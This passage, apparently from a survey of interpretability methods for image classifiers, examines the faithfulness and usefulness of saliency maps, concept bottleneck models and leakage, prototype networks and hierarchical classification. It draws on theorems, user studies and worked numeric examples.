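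Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its smoothness. The same paper's own method scored about as well as Grad-CAM after the researchers blurred its maps, although blurring adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. If a speckled map removes every other pixel of a bird, a new network can still recognise the bird from the pixels in between, whereas a smooth map removes the whole bird.

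Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR evaluates a series of new networks, so it reveals more about which pixels are informative in the dataset than about the network that needs explaining. Suppose the original network recognised kingfishers only by the river, and a faithful map highlighted the river. After researchers remove the rivers, a new network could learn to recognise the birds instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful map a poor score. Neither deletion nor ROAR can establish by itself whether a map is faithful, because deletion tests the original network on images unlike those it was trained on, and ROAR avoids that problem only by testing different networks.

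### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that no better test could remove. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the summing property described earlier, but the baseline may now be a whole set of images:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here Φⱼ is the score of input j, such as a pixel. Some models add up separate functions of their inputs, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each input the score that input would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

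Now suppose that someone wants to know how the output would respond if pixel j changed within a certain range around its present value. For instance, would brightening it raise the output or lower it? They have to answer from the scores alone. Let specificity be the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and sensitivity the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, for any rule for turning scores into answers,

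specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "lowers" gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No rule based on these scores can guarantee a better trade-off.

Two tiny ReLU networks with a single input show how this happens:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)
```

| x | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
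| g(x) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both networks' outputs rise from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1. Completeness therefore requires any such method to give the input x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases, even though raising x slightly would raise f and lower g. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any score and any two kinds of behaviour, as long as the baseline lies outside the range of inputs being considered and the family of models can represent bent lines like these, as ReLU networks can.

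The scores still correctly divide up the change from the baseline, despite the theorem. But people often take a positive score to mean that more of the feature would raise the output, or a score of zero to mean that the feature has no effect, and neither follows. The theorem also doesn't cover several cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. Plain gradients, which are not complete, reliably show how the output responds to small enough changes. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and occlusion because their scores do not have to add up, though this is no evidence in their favour.

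A worst-case result also does not show how often the methods fail on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three image collections and tried to predict from the scores of individual pixels what would happen when those pixels became up to 10% brighter or darker. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients and LIME. I give this experiment less weight than the proof, which also extends to groups of pixels, because a slight change to one pixel hardly affects most CNNs and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time.

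Their advice is to test the network directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that if changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect this with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels, so the user needs a specific question before starting.

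### Can people catch the network's mistakes?

A map's faithfulness may not determine whether it helps its users. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label, the network's confidence, a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class. One group saw only these. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, or a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small share of the pixels that gives the class the highest possible score. Another group also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image, as measured by the network's last feature maps.

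The researchers included a control that other studies often lack. One group saw heat maps from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier. These are the average percentages of correct judgements:

| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
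| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did better with the nearest training images than with Grad-CAM, and the three heat maps did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the nearest training images than with confidence scores alone. Their scores were also slightly lower with Grad-CAM, but not significantly. The dog task was very hard for laypeople. About two-thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group did.

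A third of those images were adversarial, so the averages are a poor guide to normal use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, heat maps looked more useful. Accepting the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough, with no person involved, gave the right answer 80.8% of the time. People with confidence scores reached 84.8%, and people who also had a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But maps from the program that didn't use the classifier brought a similar gain, so heat maps may help by drawing people's attention to the object rather than by telling them anything about the network. On ordinary dog photographs, the network alone was right 81.1% of the time. People with heat maps did worse, and only people shown the nearest training images did better, at 82.9%.

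Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest training images averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but there is no sign here that expertise makes heat maps more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a common shortcut for evaluating maps, measuring how well the bright area overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. This overlap correlated only weakly with whether people judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the others were close to zero. A map that highlights the whole bird doesn't help people notice that the network has named the wrong species, since the bird is in the same place either way.

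Heat maps may also give no information beyond the score they explain. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that maps changed between hospitals but did not identify which predictions were wrong. It adds that a class activation map only rearranges the class score, so it cannot be independent evidence that the score is right.

### Can people learn to predict the network?

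*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps teach people a rule that they can apply to new images. In each of three rounds, its 1,150 participants studied five images and the network's predictions for them, with or without heat maps, and then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test prevented people from reading the answers off them.

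Each participant worked on one of three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by whether the background was grass or snow. In the second, a network distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which differ in details such as their veins and edges. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The networks misclassified half the husky and fox images that participants saw, so participants could not rely on knowing the animals alone.

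The table gives people's accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, whose accuracy is set to 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The control map marks parts of the image that stand out visually, without using the network.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
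| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

This is the best evidence here that heat maps can help people understand a network. After their last round of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the husky network's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions on that task, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves task. None of the maps helped significantly with the foxes.

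Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch over the snow reveals the husky network's rule, but a viewer who sees a bright patch over a fox's ears doesn't know whether the network responded to their shape, colour or fur. To test this idea, the researchers cut out the highlighted regions and measured how visually similar they were between the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very alike. That fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across three tasks, and the researchers chose the fox pair because the network so often got it wrong. The foxes may have been difficult for other reasons, such as the network having no simple rule to learn.

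They also found that maps with better deletion scores were not more useful, and the correlation was, if anything, weakly negative. A map may mark the influential pixels accurately but still be too intricate for a person to infer a rule from it. Fel, one of the researchers, later wrote in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones.

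Some failures may occur because people misunderstand which classes a map compares. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a dog's fur. The fur may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network chose "dog" over "cat". Adding a label such as "evidence for husky rather than shih-tzu" might therefore help people more than making the map more accurate, though the fox experiment did not test this.

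### What a user study has to measure

People can do better with an explanation just because it keeps them interested, or because something else on the screen gives the answer away. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed how easily this happens, using rental prices instead of images. They asked 796 people which of two models was more accurate and gave some of them random importance scores. On one version of the data, people given random scores still chose correctly 60% of the time, perhaps because they picked the model with the smaller error on the screen. People given SHAP scores chose correctly 70% of the time, so the real gain was closer to 10 percentage points than to the 20 suggested by comparing them with guessing. On the other version, people chose correctly 53% of the time with SHAP scores and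 50% with random ones.

Recent studies of heat maps often measure plausibility, which is easier to measure than understanding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students viewed gradient maps from three differently trained networks and rated how far they agreed that each map explained the decision sufficiently and made them trust it. A person can trust a map because it outlines the object neatly, which guided backpropagation does even for a network with random weights.

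*MorphoSHAP* (2026) gave its participants a task with right and wrong answers. They saw a heat map beside an image with most of the less important parts hidden, and had to name the object from four options or say they were not sure. The researchers kept the size of the visible area the same for every method. This is a useful test of whether people can recognise an object from the highlighted region, but not of whether the network used that region. A program that finds conspicuous objects might do very well on it, and a heat map that correctly highlighted the fingers a network used to recognise a tench would do badly.

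### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

The husky task suited heat maps because the shortcut was visible and had a definite place in the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artificial cues to training images to be certain which networks relied on those cues, then tested heat maps, explanations based on concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. None of these reliably exposed an unknown cue, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can mark the background, but a viewer will probably think of the scenery before the blur.

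Some heat maps also wrongly indicated that a network depended on a cue. An engineer who trusted such a map might spend weeks removing a harmless cue from the training data.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It judges an explanation method by whether its output differs between networks that rely on a shortcut and networks that don't. Such a difference shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that a person could find it, because someone inspecting a single network has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

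Heat maps are better at raising a suspicion that the network relies on the wrong cue than at ruling it out. If the heat map for a photo of a kingfisher is bright over the river, the user can paint out the river and see whether the prediction changes. If it is bright only over the bird, the network may still depend on a blur, a faint pattern or some other cue that nobody has thought to remove.

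## Can a network explain itself through concepts or familiar examples?

Heat maps can show where in an image the evidence for a label is, but not what that evidence is. Concept-based methods are meant to describe it with properties such as "striped" or "long-billed". Prototype methods show part of a training image that the network treats as similar to part of the image being classified. Researchers have applied both ideas to trained networks and also built networks that have to use them.

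### Looking for a concept in a finished network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept of the user's choice. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. The computer runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and fits a linear boundary between them. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and points straight across the boundary to the striped side. For each photograph x of a zebra,

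sensitivity = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h is the function that turns them into the zebra logit. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive value.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, −1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−3, 1), the sensitivities are 0.4, 1.4, 0.7 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Because the score depends only on the signs, a concept that raises the logit very slightly for every photograph would score 1.

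Even a random set of photographs yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues fit the boundary many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had seemed important for zebras but failed this test. Among the results that passed, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, which suggests a shortcut like the angler's fingers.

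They also tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each, varying how often the word was wrong from one network to the next. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without words. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the word in all four networks, while for cucumbers the picture's importance grew as the words became less reliable. Fifty people who judged from heat maps instead picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

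### When the direction is not the concept

The researchers in that experiment knew which two concepts to test, but TCAV cannot reveal a cue that nobody thought of. ACE, an extension from Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), suggests concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and running them through the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, object that the cutting ignores what the network has learned, and that isolated segments probably look unlike anything in its training data.

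Finding a concept in a layer also does not show that the network uses it. A linear boundary might separate birds facing left from birds facing right even if later layers did not use the difference. TCAV goes further than such a test because it measures how the logit changes as the layer's activations move in the concept's direction. But that direction may include more than the concept, so the change may not be due to the concept alone.

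Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to grass, and the zebra logit depends only on grass. If most of the striped examples also show grass, the fitted direction might be (0.8, 0.6). A step in that direction raises the logit because of the grass component, 0.6, so TCAV gives stripes a score of 1 even though the logit does not depend on them. New random photographs would not help, because the striped examples would still contain grass. The user would need counterexamples that also contain grass. Kim and colleagues do something similar when they fit "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures.

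Knowing a concept's direction also does not let the user change that concept alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider this an important limitation because it makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction. They designed networks in which a person can change a concept on its own.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues converted ordinary CNNs into this form by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match human annotations of its concept. A second, much smaller model turns the concept scores into a label.

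Here is a second stage for two crested, bluish birds:

```
kingfisher = blue back + crest + 4·long bill − 2
blue jay   = 2·blue back + crest − 2·long bill
```

For a photograph of a kingfisher with its bill half hidden by a branch, the network might score "blue back" 0.9, "crest" 0.8 and "long bill" 0.2. The logits are then 0.5 for the kingfisher and 2.2 for the blue jay, so the network labels the bird a blue jay. A person who knows what a long bill looks like, but doesn't know either species, can see the bill behind the branch and change its score to 1. The logits become 3.7 and 0.6, and the label changes to "kingfisher".

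Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent version, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In the joint version, both stages train together, so the label can influence the concept scores. The species error rates were 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% respectively, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

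Correcting concepts improved accuracy considerably, especially for the independent version. However, the corrections were simulated on the assumption that people never misjudge a concept. The models were also more robust to one kind of shortcut. When the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then swapped the backgrounds for testing, the joint model misidentified the species 48.2% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

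The second stage is easy to interpret, at least when it is linear. The first stage is still a CNN, and nothing in the design shows how it classified the bill as long.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Concept scores are usually "soft", meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. This lets them carry extra information, an effect researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "long bill" is about 0.93 for kingfishers and 0.97 for herons. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the second stage can separate the birds by whether the score exceeds 0.95. A person who raises a kingfisher's score from 0.93 to 1 to confirm that it has a long bill would then change the prediction to heron.

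Leakage is easiest to detect when the true concepts are useless for the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes predicting whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contain neither digit. The true answer to both is always "no", so any success must come from leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with soft scores on two datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy fell to near 0.5 with "hard" scores, which can only be yes or no.

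Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores for leakage. They rely on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single concept, the leakage about the label is

I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)

In the digit example, the second term is 0. If you could always tell from the soft score for "is a 4" whether a digit was odd, and odd and even digits were equally common, the leakage would be 1 bit. The other score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

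A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the label in four designs and found 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for one called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts have little reason to carry additional information.

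### Where the accuracy comes from

On CUB, leakage is hard to separate from good recognition. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on the concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the concepts as people recorded them cannot account for most of the models' success.

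The usual training data is part of the problem. Koh and colleagues cleaned the annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of sight. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept perfectly without detecting any of them in the image. Saralajew and colleagues found that the cleaned labels match the annotations for individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that scores 95% on the cleaned labels must therefore often be predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible.

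To locate the extra information, they restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They used BagNets, the patch-based networks described earlier, and then tried to predict the species from the concept scores alone:

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
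| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, most concepts remained predictable, but the scores contained little more information about species than the human annotations did. Changing the network may alter more than patch size, so the table does not show exactly how much of the difference comes from patch size. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, as expected if training on the species labels had changed what the concept scores represent.

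Even a model limited to small patches can draw its evidence for a concept from the wrong part of the image. When the 33-pixel model was trained on the cleaned labels, its strongest evidence for head concepts was near the head 80% of the time, but its strongest evidence for body concepts was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often inferred the rest of the bird from its highly distinctive head. When it was trained on the annotations for individual photographs instead, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

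In a test of a concept embedding model (CEM), a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, the researchers also blurred the part of the image that a concept described. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they would not have shown a reader why the predictions changed.

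### Repairs, and how corrections can do harm

Hard scores remove the decimals that could hide information, but they don't prevent leakage on CUB, because a list of yes-or-no answers assigned by species can still identify the species. Another approach keeps the scores soft and penalises surplus information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such penalties consistently reduced two measures of leakage on three image collections. Saralajew and colleagues' results also support using smaller patches and labels for individual photographs, though accuracy was considerably lower.

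Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for animals omits "scales", a model that uses only that list may be unable to recognise reptiles, and its explanations would be incomplete even without leakage. He considers some leakage benign as long as the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its answers. To encourage benign leakage, he trains models to give the right label when all the listed concepts have their true values.

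Users rarely correct every concept. Suppose a network chooses between two species, and the right one leads by 1 + 3a − 3b, where a and b are the scores of two concepts that are both present. The network gives each a score of 0.2. The errors cancel, so the lead is 1 and the label is right. If a person corrects b to 1 but leaves a alone, the lead drops to −1.4 and the label becomes wrong. Correcting a as well would restore the right label. A model can therefore do well on a test where all its concepts are corrected, yet get a label wrong because a user accurately corrected just one.

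*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models with an extra channel for information missing from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had earlier proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The extra channel should hold whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and information about each concept should stay in that concept's own score. The new paper proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding. It proposes adding a training penalty whenever correcting another concept makes the prediction worse. In the experiments, combining this penalty with the earlier training goal substantially reduced harmful corrections without a loss of accuracy.

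### Comparing parts with stored examples

Prototype networks do not need a list of concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns from image labels alone and explains a prediction by pairing parts of the new image with parts of training images. In a bird classifier, it might pair the bill in a new photograph with a kingfisher's bill from a training photograph.

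At every position, the last convolutional layer gives a list of numbers, one per unit. A prototype is a list of the same length, and during training the network replaces it with the nearest list from a real training image, so that there is a picture to show. For a new image, the network calculates the squared distance d between the prototype and the list at each position. It converts the smallest distance into a similarity,

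similarity = ln((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

Suppose a network has two prototypes each for kingfishers and herons, and that every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
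| Kingfisher's bill | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Kingfisher's back | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Heron's neck | 3 | 0.29 |
| Heron's crest | 2 | 0.41 |

The logits are 2.89 for "kingfisher" and about 0.69 for "heron". A user can see which comparisons produced the result and how much each contributed. Later designs arrange prototypes in a decision tree, and radiology researchers have adapted them to mammograms.

### Similar to the network, but to the eye?

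The arithmetic is exact, but it measures distances between lists of numbers inside the network, and these can differ from how similar two patches look to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). After they added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a bird, a prototype of a head matched the bird's belly. In another experiment, ordinary JPEG compression changed the similarities enough to produce explanations that made no sense to a viewer.

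A prototype's picture can mislead even without such interference. ProtoPNet marks a small area around the best match, but, as with a class activation map, the match may depend on a much larger part of the image. The pictures also don't show which shared feature produced the match. Two blue backs could match because of their colour, the texture of the feathers or the curve of the wing.

Several designs address some of these weaknesses. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) alters properties such as hue, texture and shape and measures how much each change reduces the similarity, to add a reason such as "because of the colour". *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype. If the patches all share a shade of blue but differ in shape, the viewer can work out that the match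 depends on colour. PIP-Net (Meike Nauta and colleagues, 2023) is trained to assign the same prototypes to two altered copies of an image, so harmless changes should affect the comparison less. Proto-BagNets limit each comparison to a small patch, which ensures that the marked area is the one the network used. None of these designs makes the network measure similarity the way a person does.

### HIVE, a test with users

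In *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues tested prototype explanations on people. Nearly 1,000 participants evaluated ProtoPNet, BagNet, Grad-CAM or a tree of prototypes. In one task, they saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they recognised about 73% of correct predictions but only about 46% of wrong ones, so they accepted more than half of the network's mistakes. People using the other methods also tended to accept wrong predictions.

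The participants also rated how alike the paired parts looked, and their ratings often differed from the network's similarities. This disagreement, found with unaltered images, supports Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. A plausible pair of pictures may be especially persuasive as an explanation, because nearly any two birds have parts that look somewhat alike. HIVE does not show that prototypes are useless to an expert, who might notice a mismatch that a layperson would miss.

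### Finding prototypes in an ordinary CNN

ProtoPNet requires special training, but Boubekki and Clemmensen argue that an ordinary CNN already resembles a prototype network if it averages its last feature maps before a linear layer. To get a class's logit, such a network in effect takes the dot product of the class's weights with the activations at each position, then averages the results, as in the derivation of class activation maps. The weights can be called a prototype and each dot product a similarity.

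These "prototypes" represent their classes poorly because training optimizes the weights to separate classes, not to resemble them. Suppose the averaged features of cats lie around (3, 1) and those of dogs around (1, 3). The direction that best separates cats from dogs is (1, −1), and its cosine similarity with a typical cat's features is only 0.45. On CUB, Boubekki and Clemmensen measured an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between a class's weights and its images.

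One method uses k-means clustering, which divides points into groups and represents each group by its average. It clusters the training images of each class separately, using features from a trained CNN, and gives a new image the class of the nearest average. With a ResNet34, its accuracy on CUB was 78.6%, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Clustering the features at individual positions, which allows explanations of parts of an image, gave 75.2% accuracy. Adding features from two earlier blocks of layers produced more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

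The clusters do not fully explain the original network, because the clustered version is a different classifier that uses the same features. Two classifiers with accuracies of 78.6% and 79.1% could disagree on up to 42% of images if they never misclassified the same image. A user could avoid this problem by using the clustered classifier instead, since its explanations describe its own final step. But that classifier still measures similarity inside the network, so the objection to ProtoPNet also applies to it.

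### Should high-stakes uses require built-in interpretability?

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for designs with built-in interpretability in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it would equal that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

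This argument is persuasive when the explanation is meant to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against a narrow, testable claim, such as how far the kingfisher logit falls without the river, because that claim may be true without standing in for the model.

Rudin adds that even an accurate explanation may omit too much to be useful, and gives heat maps as an example. The user studies in the previous section largely support her. She argues that people in a courtroom or a hospital need to check the model's reasoning and combine it with facts the model did not have, so a partial account can do serious harm.

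Her remaining premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that perform about equally well, and she expects that a large enough collection of them will include one that people can understand. She supports this mainly with tables of meaningful measurements. For example, a few rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. Pixels have no such meaning, so an interpretable image classifier has to learn its own features, and the evidence there is mixed:

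| Design, tested on CUB | Accuracy | Ordinary network in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Joint concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Independent concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Clustered classifier (Boubekki and Clemmensen) | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPNet (Boubekki and Clemmensen) | 66.4% | 79.1% |

Chen and colleagues had reported that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as ordinary networks, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on how researchers train it. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. This task suits a concept bottleneck because radiologists already use its ten concepts to assign the grade.

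The small losses in the table are less reassuring than they look. The joint bottleneck nearly matches an ordinary network partly because its scores can carry information that their names do not convey. When Saralajew and colleagues blocked the main ways this could happen, species accuracy fell to 43%. On CUB, the designs that keep most of their accuracy are therefore not the ones with the most reliable explanations, although better annotations might narrow the gap.

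Rudin's practical proposal still holds given this evidence, because it is conditional. She suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. Where the interpretable model is less accurate, people have to decide how much accuracy they would give up. On average, HIVE's participants said they would want a model without explanations to be about 6 percentage points more accurate before choosing it for low-risk uses, and about 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They valued explanations highly even though the explanations had led them to accept more than half of the wrong predictions.

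## How does flat classification differ from a sequence of decisions?

Concepts and prototypes describe the evidence for a label. Other researchers have tried to explain how the label is chosen by building classifiers that start with broad groups and narrow them down, such as from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". When such a classifier makes a mistake, a user might be able to see which step went wrong. This only works if the steps shown are the ones that produced the label, and papers call designs "hierarchical" whether or not that is true.

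### Layers, labels and decisions

An ordinary CNN builds its features in stages, but it chooses among all its labels at once, which is flat classification.

Hierarchical classification arranges the labels in a tree, with the classes as leaves and broader groups as inner nodes. The tree may come from biology, a clustering program or WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns by meaning. A network can use such a tree in training, or report its results by group, without choosing between groups. A sequential classifier does choose between groups, and each choice limits the next. After it chooses "vehicle", for example, it can no longer output "cat". Li, Song and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in a survey of ways to combine networks with decision trees. They reserve the name "neural decision tree" for models that have both a class hierarchy and branches that carry out the decisions.

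A network's layers are easy to confuse with the levels of a label tree, partly because the two are related. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that the early layers of CNNs can separate broad groups of classes quite well after a few rounds of training, while later layers need much longer to separate individual classes. The networks' mistakes also followed a hierarchy of similar classes. But an early layer with enough information to tell animals from vehicles has not decided between them, and later layers can use or ignore that information.

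Overwriting an intermediate result is one way to test whether it is a decision. If changing "animal" to "vehicle" halfway through can't change the final label, the intermediate result was only an output, not a decision.

### Any flat output can be drawn as a tree

Suppose a flat network gives a photograph these logits:

| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0.559 |
| dog | 1 | 0.028 |
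| car | 3.1 | 0.227 |
| truck | 2.9 | 0.186 |

It answers "cat". Anyone can now add up the probabilities and present the answer as a path:

P(animal) = 0.559 + 0.028 = 0.587

P(cat, given animal) = 0.559 / 0.587 = 0.953

P(animal) · P(cat, given animal) = 0.559

A screen could show "animal (59%), then cat (95%)", although the network never compared animals with vehicles. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula, which applies to any set of class probabilities and any tree, even one whose groups make no sense. If one group contains cats and trucks and the other dogs and cars, the path becomes "cat or truck (74%), then cat (75%)", and the product is still 0.559. A displayed path is therefore no evidence of how the network reached its label.

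The sums have other uses. *United We Learn Better* (2021) uses them to get probabilities for broader groups from a network that only predicts leaves. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) uses them to compare its own training method with ordinary training on photographs of aircraft, and reports that its method identified the aircraft's family at least as well for 59 of 70 families.

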